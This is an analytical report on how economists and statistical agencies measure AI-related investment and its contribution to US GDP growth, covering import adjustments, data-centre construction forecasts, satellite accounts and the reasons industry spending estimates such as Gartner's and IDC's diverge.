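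Economists also disagree about how much of the spending goes abroad. Brandsaas and colleagues treat all construction (30% of spending) as domestic and assume that 80% of equipment (the other 70%) is imported, which makes the domestic share 44%. Furman assumes import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction, which leaves 25% for domestic producers. He notes that the trade data would support an even higher import share. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a later Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), puts the imported share at about half, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Before any knock-on effects, $100 billion of investment would therefore add $44 billion to GDP under Brandsaas and colleagues' assumptions, $25 billion under Furman's and about $50 billion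 under the later paper's.

### AI's contribution to growth

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. For example, a category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 30% contributes 0.6 percentage points.

Soto and colleagues apply this to software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for net imports of computers and parts. They estimate that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The contribution was about 1.18 points before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports.

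| Estimate | What counts as AI | Period | Points before imports | Points after imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Information-processing equipment and software | Q1 2025 | Above 1 | About 0.3 |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | Construction and above-trend computers | 2025 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Soto and colleagues | Software, data centres, power facilities and computers | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
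| Soto and colleagues | Same categories | Q1 2026 | About 1.18 | 0.73 |

The contribution after imports is very unstable. It rose fivefold between the last two rows, while the contribution before imports rose by a little more than half. Carpinelli and colleagues' figure also jumped, from about 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.6 in the second, then fell to 0.2 in the third.

Part of the instability comes from the timing of shipments. In the first quarter of 2025, when importers were stocking up before new tariffs, computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% and computer investment at 104%. A server still in an importer's warehouse counts as inventory, not computer investment. An estimate that subtracts all computer imports but leaves out inventories therefore understates AI's contribution while companies stockpile and overstates it while they use up the stock.

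Soto and colleagues subtract only some imported computers, because others go to households. They scale the subtraction by the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods, which include everything from aircraft engines to toys. If businesses buy a larger fraction of imported computers than of these goods as a whole, which seems likely during a server boom, the subtraction is too small and the estimate of AI's contribution is too large.

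Patro and Rubinton (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, use a wider set of categories in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. They conclude that AI-related investment contributed significantly to US growth in the first nine months of 2025. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), they count information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Including research may let their measure capture the cost of developing models, but it also brings in a lot of research unrelated to AI.

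The newsletter Platypus Economics attributes more than three fifths of growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, a category it puts at 4–5% of the economy. That is more than three times Furman's above-trend figure, so the category must include a lot of spending that the above-trend method would treat as ordinary. The newsletter acknowledges that this kind of accounting doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

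Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. That effect accumulated from mid-2024, so it adds only about 0.15 points to growth a year. The model allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment, but Furman attributes the small effect almost entirely to imports. He did not include any productivity gains from AI.

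Carpinelli and colleagues also use a second method, which needs no separate correction for imported servers. It adds up the value added by technology industries, which is the value of their output minus the inputs they buy. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. Unlike the investment figures, these include income from data centres that are already running. But they also cover much of the IT sector, so Carpinelli and colleagues accept that they probably overstate AI's contribution.

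Epoch AI's series tracks data-centre spending relative to GDP, in current dollars and without subtracting imports, so it does not measure how much that spending contributes to economic growth.

### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of annualised GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of upward revisions to investment and consumer spending. The revision raised both AI-related investment and imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that the investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted. On his measure, which covers computers and software but not data-centre construction, AI added almost nothing to growth in the strongest quarter of the year so far.

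Analysts at the company Eyler estimated for the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth and made up 28% of all US imports. They linked the increase to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due to start on December 4. If companies were buying early, some of the equipment may have gone into storage. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) also points in this direction. It attributes the rise in investment mainly to inventories and equipment, with wholesalers and manufacturers adding most to inventories. Chinn's near-zero result may therefore be too low, although BEA's release doesn't show how much of the inventory was AI hardware.

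Prices also rose that quarter, so dollar spending on computers grew faster than price-adjusted investment. BEA's growth rates are price-adjusted, so the 37.4% growth in computer investment and the 13.1% rise in prices together imply that dollar spending grew about 55% (1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554). For most of the period covered by Epoch AI's series, price-adjusted investment instead grew faster than dollar spending, because chips and servers improved so quickly. A forecaster who assumed that this was still true would have overestimated how much equipment the extra dollars bought.

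Revisions can also be as large as the effect economists are trying to measure. BEA raised its growth estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 1.6% to 2.1%, mostly because it revised imports down, according to *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The revision was slightly larger than Soto and colleagues' entire import adjustment for that quarter. By October 2026, BEA had also lowered its growth estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 0.5% to 0.2%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026).

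### Why computing power can grow faster than GDP

An imported chip does as much computing as one made in Arizona. If a company installs $100 billion of imported servers, the country has $100 billion more equipment, even though the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Subtracting imports is right for measuring American production, but a forecaster who did the same when measuring computing power would leave out most of the chips.

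The import share may also stay high for some time. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that US manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up only about 3% of manufacturing output. Where AI demand strains American suppliers most, it has mostly raised prices and imports.

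Data-centre investment can also subtract from GDP growth while companies are adding AI chips very rapidly, because GDP growth depends on the change in investment, while the amount of computing added depends on its level. In one of Brandsaas and colleagues' scenarios, data-centre investment falls from an annual rate of $413 billion at the end of 2026 to $357 billion at the end of 2027, and it contributes −0.17 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027, before the import adjustment. Yet $357 billion is about twice the rate at the end of 2025, so at similar prices companies would be adding computing power about twice as fast as they were then.

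For a capability forecast, then, investment before the import adjustment is the better official figure, though Klein (2026) warns in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* that it is difficult to line up companies' capex numbers with BEA's. Klein calculates that the five hyperscalers' spending in the first quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 2% of US GDP.

Part of the difficulty is that hyperscalers spend some of their money outside the United States. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $830 billion at an annual rate. If 70% of that was in the United States, the share that Epoch AI assumes for networking equipment, their domestic spending was about $580 billion. This is well above Furman's $440 billion of above-trend investment but below the $840 billion total for his categories. It makes sense that the above-trend figure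 is lower, because hyperscalers were already buying servers before 2023 and the above-trend method treats continued purchases at that trend as part of the baseline. Differences in timing and Amazon's warehouses probably explain some of the gap too.

### Forecasting from building plans

BEA's series show investment only after it has happened. To look ahead, Brandsaas and colleagues use records of individual data-centre projects from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks American building projects. Each record includes the project's stage and its estimated cost, which appears to cover equipment as well as the building. New plans averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, then rose to almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

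Many of these projects will never go ahead, and the rest will take time. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated the abandonment rate and the typical delays from projects since 2003:

| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before construction | 33% | 30% |
| Average time from plan to start | 11 months | 15 months |
| Average time from start to completion | 9 months | 20 months |

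Larger projects take longer to build, so the forecast makes construction time depend on cost:

> months from start to completion = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

A $1 billion project takes about 19 months by this formula, and a $10 billion project about 24. The forecast spreads each project's cost evenly over the construction period. This is a compromise, because builders do most of the construction work early and install much of the equipment late.

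For example, a $1 billion data centre that entered planning in September 2025 has a 67% chance of going ahead. If it does, construction starts around August 2026 and costs about $53 million a month until early 2028. Brandsaas and colleagues simulated all the projects 1,000 times, varying the parameters slightly and randomly selecting which projects companies abandon.

On average across the simulations, investment rose from an annual rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of the simulations, the last figure was between about $240 billion and $450 billion. The results cluster around two values because the total depends heavily on whether a few enormous projects, such as Stargate, go ahead.

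To validate the simulation, Brandsaas and colleagues compared the simulated history with their above-trend measure from the national accounts, and the two were similar. This is encouraging, but the test isn't fully independent, because the Census Bureau draws its construction sample from Dodge's data and so the same projects feed into both measures. The comparison also ended in 2025, before most of the predicted increase.

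Furman's later figure of $440 billion for the third quarter of 2026 fits the forecast path well, since the three scenarios for the fourth quarter range from $413 billion to $526 billion. The match is only approximate because he includes communications equipment, which the Federal Reserve measure leaves out. He also expects above-trend spending to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026, or about $540 billion a year, slightly above the highest scenario.

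This performance is impressive given how unusual the new projects are. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated abandonment and delays from projects that cost $100 million on average, while plans from 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. They estimated construction times for projects over $250 million from only 48 completed data centres.

Forecasts beyond about a year depend on plans that nobody has announced yet, so Brandsaas and colleagues used three scenarios. If new plans arrive at a quarter of their average 2024–2025 pace, investment reaches an annual rate of about $360 billion by the end of 2027. At the full 2024–2025 pace it reaches about $610 billion, and at twice that pace about $930 billion.

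The abandonment rate matters much less than the number of new plans. It has varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year, and a rise from 33% to 45% would lower average investment by 18%. The highest 2027 scenario is more than two and a half times the lowest, and they differ only in the number of new plans.

Carollo and colleagues have since updated the outlook with projects announced up to May 2026. According to 金融界, data-centre investment in their neutral scenario exceeds an annual rate of $880 billion, or more than 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. That is over 40% above the earlier paper's middle scenario and close to its highest.

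Supply constraints could still hold this back. Carollo and colleagues point to queues for grid connections, shortages of chips and local restrictions on data centres. Delivery times for some gas turbines have also risen from two years to more than five. The earlier forecast uses historical delays from a period when developers rarely faced all of these constraints at once. If construction now takes longer, much of the investment will still happen, but some of the chips forecast for 2027 won't be running until 2028 or later.

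## Can official accounts be redesigned to show AI separately?

Statistical agencies can show AI separately without changing how they calculate GDP, and American and British statisticians are working on it, but by late November 2026 neither country's agency appeared to have published any figures. Researchers have published estimates, but these rest on strong assumptions. One team used patent counts to estimate AI investment in the European Union at €257 billion in 2023, and another estimated that American AI output was growing by more than 2,000% a year.

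### Who invests when a company rents AI?

Rent paid to a cloud company usually counts as intermediate consumption, so who invests depends on who owns the server, even if the same company uses it for the same work. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, call this the cloud asset boundary problem. For example, a bank could get its AI in four ways:

| What the bank does | Who invests in the servers | How the bank's spending counts |
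|---|---|---|
| Buys servers | The bank | Investment |
| Signs a long contract for dedicated servers and bears the operating risk | The bank, under new international rules | Investment, as a finance lease |
| Pays per query for access to a model | The cloud company | Intermediate consumption |
| Rents servers to build its own model | The cloud company | Usually intermediate consumption, although the model lasts for years |

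The new rules in the second row come from the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for calculating GDP. The revision also treats a software licence of a year or more as the user's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud. But it still counts pay-per-use access as intermediate consumption, and Bontadini and colleagues consider such access the fastest-growing part of AI-related cloud spending.

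They propose treating these payments as rent on "shadow capital", equipment and software that a company uses but doesn't own:

> payment for AI services = rental rate × shadow capital

If the bank pays $10 million a year, and a year's use costs half the capital's value, the bank is using $20 million of capital. The national total stays roughly the same, because the servers were already counted as the cloud company's capital. The adjustment moves capital income from the industry that owns the equipment to the industries that use it. When Bontadini and colleagues tried this on US data, it noticeably raised the share of income going to digital capital outside the software industry, but they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud services.

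Forecasters can mostly ignore the boundary problem if they only want to know how many servers a country has, since the accounts include each server either way. The problem matters for estimating the frontier developers' share of computing power, because the servers they rent appear under the cloud companies, along with those used by every other customer. Shadow capital would not fully solve this, because it assigns capital to whole industries, and forecasters need figures for a handful of companies.

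### Can training a model count as investment?

A trained model is useful for more than a year, so it fits the economic definition of an asset. National accounts already treat software and research as assets. BEA began counting software as investment in 1999, according to Highfill and Samuels, and the SNA added research and development in its 2008 revision.

When a company makes such an asset for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians add up the costs and usually include a mark-up. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on rented computing, $300 million on researchers and $200 million on preparing training data. Statisticians would record an investment of $1.5 billion before any mark-up, regardless of how much the model later earns.

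The American accounts don't show AI investment separately. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates research spending from National Science Foundation surveys (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*), so its estimates include training costs only if developers report them as research. The foundation first asked companies about AI research in its 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported some, but it has not asked consistently since. Asking every year would be a fairly cheap way to get an annual figure close to training expenditure.

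The 2025 SNA goes further by naming AI as an asset. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guidance behind this change puts AI systems on a separate line within computer software and counts the cost of training datasets as investment in data. In the example above, the AI line would show $1.3 billion and the data line $200 million.

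Fonteneau and colleagues warn that adding up costs may understate what AI systems are worth. For a capability forecast, this is an advantage, because training compute depends on what developers spend, while a model's market value also reflects competition and hype. The bigger drawback is the delay, since they expect the first national estimates under the new rules by 2029–2030. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that, without a compute slowdown, AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2029, so the first official series on AI assets could arrive too late to help predict that milestone.

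### Satellite accounts in the United States and Britain

A satellite account is quicker because it regroups data that an agency already has. BEA has made such accounts for outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. It starts from its supply and use tables, which record the value of each product, the industry that makes it and who buys it. Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, describe three steps:

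1. Choose the product categories that belong to AI.
2. Estimate how much of each category is AI.
3. Use the tables to calculate the industries' output, employment and contribution to GDP.

The second step is the hardest because the tables, though detailed, have no category that contains only AI. BEA would have to estimate AI's share of each category from outside sources, such as chip makers' financial reports, commercial databases or the number of data scientists in an industry. If a category of computer services is worth $300 billion and outside data suggest that 20% of it is AI, the account would include $60 billion. Because the 20% comes from outside data, publishing it in an official account would not make it much more certain than a private estimate. Highfill and colleagues say that new government surveys could improve the estimate, but would take many years.

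In June 2026 BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). The work covers activities including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November BEA still listed the release as planned for 2026, so it had probably not published the figures by then. They may appear under the name "SI economy", because President Trump ordered the executive branch in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and BEA has changed its wording accordingly.

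These statistics may be less useful to forecasters than their name suggests. They measure production, but forecasters need the part of the tables showing what American companies buy, including imported servers. Satellite accounts also tend to be published late. BEA published its 2022 digital economy figures in December 2023, and a similar delay for AI would be long enough for computing capacity to triple.

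Britain is at an earlier stage. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI, and its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (revised in September 2026) explains how it plans to use them. A thematic account is a kind of satellite account that follows the core rules of the national accounts, so British companies' spending on pay-per-use AI will probably still count as intermediate consumption.

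The ONS has not yet settled questions of ownership and residency, which matter more in Britain than in the United States. If a London company trains a model on an American company's servers in Ireland, the servers are Irish investment and the rent is a British import, but the finished model may be a British asset. A British account could therefore show a lot of AI investment when the country has few AI chips, or little investment when it has many.

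### The European estimates

Fonteneau and colleagues, working at the OECD with the European Commission, did not wait for new data. They took existing spending totals for each EU country and multiplied them by "AI intensity coefficients", which are estimates of AI's share:

> AI investment = sum over categories of (total spending × AI share)

| Category | Where the AI share comes from | AI investment in 2023 |
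|---|---|---|
| Skills, almost entirely the pay of computing specialists | University places with AI content, divided by the number of computing specialists with degrees | €105 billion |
| Software, computers and telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of computing and telecoms patents | €95 billion |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and of scientific publications | €33 billion |
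| Brands, design and organisation | AI patents as a share of all patents | €23 billion |

About 41% of the €257 billion total is spending on skills, mostly wages, and only €15 billion (6%) is computer hardware. In an earlier estimate that also started from the national accounts, the Commission's Joint Research Centre put AI investment in 2020 at only €12.7–16 billion. Growth alone can't plausibly explain a sixteenfold difference in three years, so most of it must come from different definitions and methods.

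Patents are also a poor guide to spending. Lithuania had more AI patents than computing and telecoms patents, which is possible because the two definitions only partly overlap. Its coefficient was 1.33, so the method estimated €1.7 billion of AI software spending from about €1.3 billion of total software spending. Romania had no AI patents, so its AI spending on computers was estimated at zero. When Fonteneau and colleagues averaged the patent share with the share of AI specialists, the Romanian figure rose to nearly €1.5 billion. The EU total fell by only 6%, because large changes in individual countries partly cancelled out.

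The published range of €220–294 billion does not capture this uncertainty. Fonteneau and colleagues calculated the range by multiplying each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. AI's share of all patents averages 3.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so their method varies the coefficient by only about 2% of its value. Adding or subtracting one standard deviation would vary it by about 75%.

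The method is even less reliable for measuring growth. Estimated AI investment in equipment and software fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents fell. The patents behind the 2023 estimates date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so a forecaster could mistake an earlier change in patenting for a fall in AI spending. The coefficients give a rough comparison between large countries, but they are far too slow and indirect for forecasting capability.

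### Measuring an "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, start from computers instead of spending categories. They took projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use and converted them into hours of work by each type of chip. Then they multiplied the hours by what each chip costs to rent:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
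| Computing capacity | 1.1 million H100e | 3.4 million H100e | 10.7 million H100e |
| AI GDP, before price adjustment | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

Spending grew by more than 140% a year and capacity by more than 200%. The spending figure is partly hypothetical because it includes the rent that a company such as Google would pay if it did not own its chips. It therefore measures computing in use rather than the year's equipment purchases.

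To get from computing to GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island. The island sells AI services to the rest of the economy and imports electricity and labour. It also trains models, which count as investment. They assume that half the computing goes to training and half to inference, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing behind them. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

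> AI GDP = training (109.6) + AI services (164.4) − electricity (11.9) − labour (11.3) ≈ 251

New chips don't appear in the sum because the island imports them, so they cancel out as imported servers do in American GDP.

Nearly everything in this calculation is a fixed multiple of computing expenditure. AI GDP is 1.2 times that spending, minus electricity and a little data-centre labour, so it adds almost no information beyond the spending figure itself. However, the unknown split between training and inference has little effect on the result. If inference used 30% of computing instead of 50%, AI GDP would be $233 billion, and at 70% it would be $268 billion.

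### How much depends on algorithmic progress?

The growth of more than 2,000% a year appears only after Korinek and McKelvey adjust for quality. For inference, they use the price of tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for AI. The cheapest model at a given level of performance became about 97% cheaper per token each year. Because models also began to write longer answers, the price of an answer fell by less, 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI output as it did a year earlier. For training, they assume that algorithmic progress makes each unit of computing nearly three times as productive every year.

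With half the computing in each use, the result for 2025 is a simple average. Quality-adjusted inference grew 38.5-fold and training 8.9-fold, which gives 23.7-fold growth overall, an increase of 2,270%. This can also be split into three factors:

> 23.7 ≈ 2.4 (more spending) × 1.3 (more computing per dollar) × 7.5 (better algorithms and other price cuts)

The last factor is by far the largest, and Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, likewise name algorithmic progress as the main driver. It is also the least certain factor. Repeating the calculation for 2025 with other assumptions gives very different growth rates:

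| Assumption | Inference output | Training output | Growth in AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey's | × 38.5 | × 8.9 | 2,270% |
| Their algorithmic gains take two years instead of one | × 11.0 | × 5.3 | about 710% |
| Inference algorithms improve only as fast as training algorithms | × 8.9 | × 8.9 | about 790% |
| Inference prices fall by 38.5% a year | × 3.9 | × 8.9 | about 540% |
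| No algorithmic progress | × 3.1 | × 3.1 | 214% |

The 38.5% in the fourth row comes from Bontadini and colleagues, who tracked the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. They divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%, but even the top of that range is far below 94%.

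Korinek and McKelvey's price index measures how quickly an existing level of performance gets cheaper, while Bontadini and colleagues' measures what customers pay for the newest models, adjusted for quality. That quality adjustment has a serious weakness, because Epoch AI's capability index has no natural zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so dividing by the score treats GPT-5 as 15% better. If Epoch AI had set the scale 100 points lower, the same improvement would count as 67%. The 38.5% is therefore no more the true rate than the 94%, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of price index matters.

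Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had overstated the quality gains, and the last row of the table supports them. Their price-adjusted levels are harder to interpret, because the calculation values 2025's output at 2023's much higher prices, and nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The result is a 2025 AI GDP of $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the whole US economy.

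Another reason for forecasters to avoid the quality-adjusted series is that it already includes improvements in benchmark performance, so using it to predict capability would partly mean predicting capability from itself. The series for spending and computing capacity don't have this problem.

Those two series need checking as well. Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, and consider it consistent with the first after allowing for geography. But the chip-sales estimate has worldwide spending growing by 291% in 2024, while the first has US spending growing by 145%. If both were right, the American share of AI computing would have fallen by more than a third in one year, which seems unlikely.

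Their capacity figure also looks high. If 10.7 million H100e is the average for the year, spending of $219 billion works out at a plausible rent of $2.34 an hour for each. At the estimated growth rate, American capacity would then have reached about 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's sales figures imply that only about 12–16 million were running worldwide. A constant overestimate would matter only to a forecaster who used the level of capacity, for example to judge how large a training run could be.

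This method could still produce the most timely of the series discussed here, because analysts can update electricity use, chip sales and rents during the year. At present it is a one-off estimate that ends in 2025 and relies on electricity projections from 2024. It also doesn't measure how much computing goes to training, which Korinek and McKelvey had to assume was 50%. Cloud companies and developers have better information about this split. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining official surveys with usage data from AI providers to track adoption by industry and region. If providers also reported how many chip-hours they used for training, statisticians could replace the assumption with a measured figure.

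## Why do industry estimates of AI spending differ so widely?

Until statistical agencies publish figures for AI, forecasters often rely on estimates from research firms, investors and banks. These estimates differ mainly in what they count, and those that count nearly the same thing are fairly close. For 2025, IDC put worldwide spending on AI servers and storage at $318 billion (Dubach, 2026, *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*), and a January forecast by Gartner (2026) implies about $283 billion for AI servers. But IDC's headline figure for AI spending that year is $307 billion, while Gartner's is $1.76 trillion.

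### What each publisher counts

Dubach describes how IDC and Menlo Ventures produce their estimates. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, and Semafor reports one by economists at Goldman Sachs. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) gives the newest breakdown of Gartner's total.

| Publisher | Latest figure | Method | What it includes | Who pays |
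|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $2.75 trillion in 2026, $4.05 trillion in 2027 | Top-down forecast by product | Servers, chips, phones and PCs with AI features, software, services | Clients, who buy the full forecast |
| IDC, AI solutions | $307 billion in 2025 | Top-down, from vendors' market shares and surveys | Software, services and hardware that businesses buy for AI | Clients |
| IDC, AI infrastructure | $318 billion in 2025 | Server shipments | Servers and storage | Clients |
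| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion in 2025 | Survey of 495 US decision-makers | Generative AI applications, models and tools | The venture capital firm |
| TrendForce | $957 billion in 2026, over $1.5 trillion in 2027 | Sum over nine companies | All their capex | Clients |
| Stanford AI Index | $344.7 billion in 2025 | Database of deals | Private investment in AI companies | A university institute |
| Goldman Sachs | About $700 billion in 2026 | Economists' estimate | Data centres and other infrastructure | The bank, for its clients |

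Gartner's clients include technology companies that want to know the size of their own market, which helps explain why Gartner uses so many categories. A company that sells security software can look up AI cybersecurity ($51 billion in 2026) and ignore the total. But news reports can mistake one category for the total. In July, ANI's *AI Market to Grow 63% to $64 Billion by 2026* (2026) presented Gartner's $64 billion forecast for AI models and platforms as the whole AI market.

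IDC's solutions and infrastructure series have similar totals but overlap only a little. Dubach attributes about 24% of the solutions total, or $74 billion, to hardware. The infrastructure series includes more than four times as much, so the solutions series must leave out most AI servers. This is probably because hyperscalers buy most of the servers, while the solutions series covers what ordinary businesses buy.

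Menlo Ventures has the narrowest definition. Its 2025 estimate of $37 billion, up from $11.5 billion in 2024, covers only American businesses. It consists of about $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for access to models, $4 billion for infrastructure to train models and $1.5 billion for other tools. The $4 billion can't include the frontier developers' own training, since OpenAI alone reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Menlo's estimate is the smallest in the table, even though a venture capital firm has an interest in making the AI market look large.

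TrendForce expects the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to rise 106% in 2026, to about $957 billion. This implies about $465 billion in 2025, which looks low because Epoch AI puts five of the nine at nearly half a trillion dollars. TrendForce probably uses a narrower definition of capex. Its growth rate is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own guidance. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, which leaves $227 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. The equivalent remainder for 2025 is between $49 billion and $84 billion, depending on whether the big four's finance leases count. Either the other five companies are spending around three to five times as much as in 2025, or TrendForce expects the big four to exceed their guidance.

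Goldman Sachs's estimate is close to that guidance. Its economists think companies are also beginning to spend a comparable amount on intangible capital, such as software and the reorganisation of work around AI. They also think company accounts mostly treat this spending as an ordinary expense. If they are right, AI investment including intangibles could be about twice the capex figure. The extra spending would matter for productivity but would not add chips.

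Estimates can also differ because they cover different periods. Dubach adds up the AI revenue that vendors disclose and gets $100–135 billion after removing overlaps. This is a run rate, which means that it scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to about $20 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew by a steady percentage in between, OpenAI's revenue during 2025 was about $11.6 billion:

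> (20 − 6) / ln(20 / 6) ≈ 11.6

The company's run rate at the end of 2025 was therefore about 70% higher than its revenue for the year.

### From $307 billion to $1.48 trillion

Gartner's forecast of September 2025 is the best one to compare with IDC's because it still listed phones and PCs separately. Here is how the two firms' figures for 2025 differ, in billions of dollars:

| | Gartner | IDC, AI solutions | Difference |
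|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs with AI features | 389 | 0 | 389 |
| Servers and chips | 477 | 74 | 403 |
| Software, services, models and rented computing | 613 | 249 | 364 |
| Published total | 1,479 | 307 | 1,172 |

(The shares that Dubach gives for IDC add up to 105%, so the IDC rows come to slightly more than the total.)

Dubach attributes almost the whole gap to devices and to Gartner's generous counting of servers and chips. But judging by the table, software and services seem to matter nearly as much as either. Each of the three accounts for about a third of the gap, so Gartner's total would still be more than three times IDC's without phones and PCs.

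The phones are still the strangest item. Gartner (2025) expected people to buy 369 million phones with generative AI features in 2025 for $298 billion, an average of $807 each. Its AI forecast includes the same $298 billion, so Gartner counts the entire price of each phone as AI spending, including the camera and the screen. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock has acknowledged that buyers mostly get the AI along with the product rather than specifically choosing it.

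Devices made up an even larger share of Gartner's earlier forecast for generative AI. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that spending on generative AI would reach $644 billion that year, including $398 billion (62%) for devices and $181 billion for servers. A forecaster who used the total to measure the computing available for generative AI would mostly have been counting consumer electronics.

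### How Gartner's categories have changed

Gartner has published five versions of its AI spending forecast since September 2025. The July figures come from Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast puts the chatbot era on a 2027* (2026), with those for 2025 and 2027 calculated from the growth it reports.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Change in categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
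| September 2025 | $1,479 billion | $2,023 billion | | |
| January 2026 | $1,757 billion | $2,528 billion | $3,337 billion | Adds cybersecurity, data and networks; merges devices into infrastructure |
| May 2026 | $1,765 billion | $2,596 billion | $3,493 billion | |
| July 2026 | about $1,786 billion | $2,670 billion | about $3,630 billion | Separates agents from software; adds consumer agents and assistants |
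| November 2026 | | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion | |

The largest break came in January, when Gartner told clients that comparisons with its earlier estimates were "not meaningful" because it had widened their scope, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026). Gartner's press release omits this warning, which makes the break easy to miss. Dubach describes the January release as a forecast for 2026 that left the 2025 figure unchanged, but Gartner's table raises the 2025 figure by $279 billion.

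As with the May forecast, setting the September headline for 2025 against the January headline for 2026 exaggerates growth, in this case to 71%. Because the January forecast also gives a figure for 2025, a forecaster can split this growth in two:

> 2,528 / 1,479 = (1,757 / 1,479) × (2,528 / 1,757)
>
> 1.71 = 1.19 × 1.44

The 1.19 ratio compares two figures for 2025, so it includes no growth in spending between 2025 and 2026. It reflects wider categories and whatever Gartner had learned about 2025 since September. Under the new definition, spending growth from 2025 to 2026 is 44%.

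More than half of the $279 billion increase came from AI services, a category that already existed. Gartner's 2025 figure for AI services rose by $157 billion, while infrastructure rose by $81 billion and everything else by $40 billion. The services figure probably rose because Gartner began to include indirect services, meaning consulting and installation projects in which AI is only a supporting part. In September, Gartner forecast $325 billion of AI services for 2026. In January, it forecast $333 billion of direct services and $256 billion of indirect ones. The new direct figure is close to the old total, which suggests that Gartner made the category about three quarters larger by adding indirect services, without changing its name.

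A forecaster who needs a longer series can link the growth rates from each version of Gartner's forecast. The January version gives spending growth of 54% for 2025, the July version gives 49.5% for 2026, and the November version gives 47.5% for 2027. The September version gives 2024 spending as $988 billion.

> Headline figures: 4,050 / 988 = 4.1, or 60% a year
>
> Linked growth rates: 1.54 × 1.495 × 1.475 = 3.4, or 50% a year

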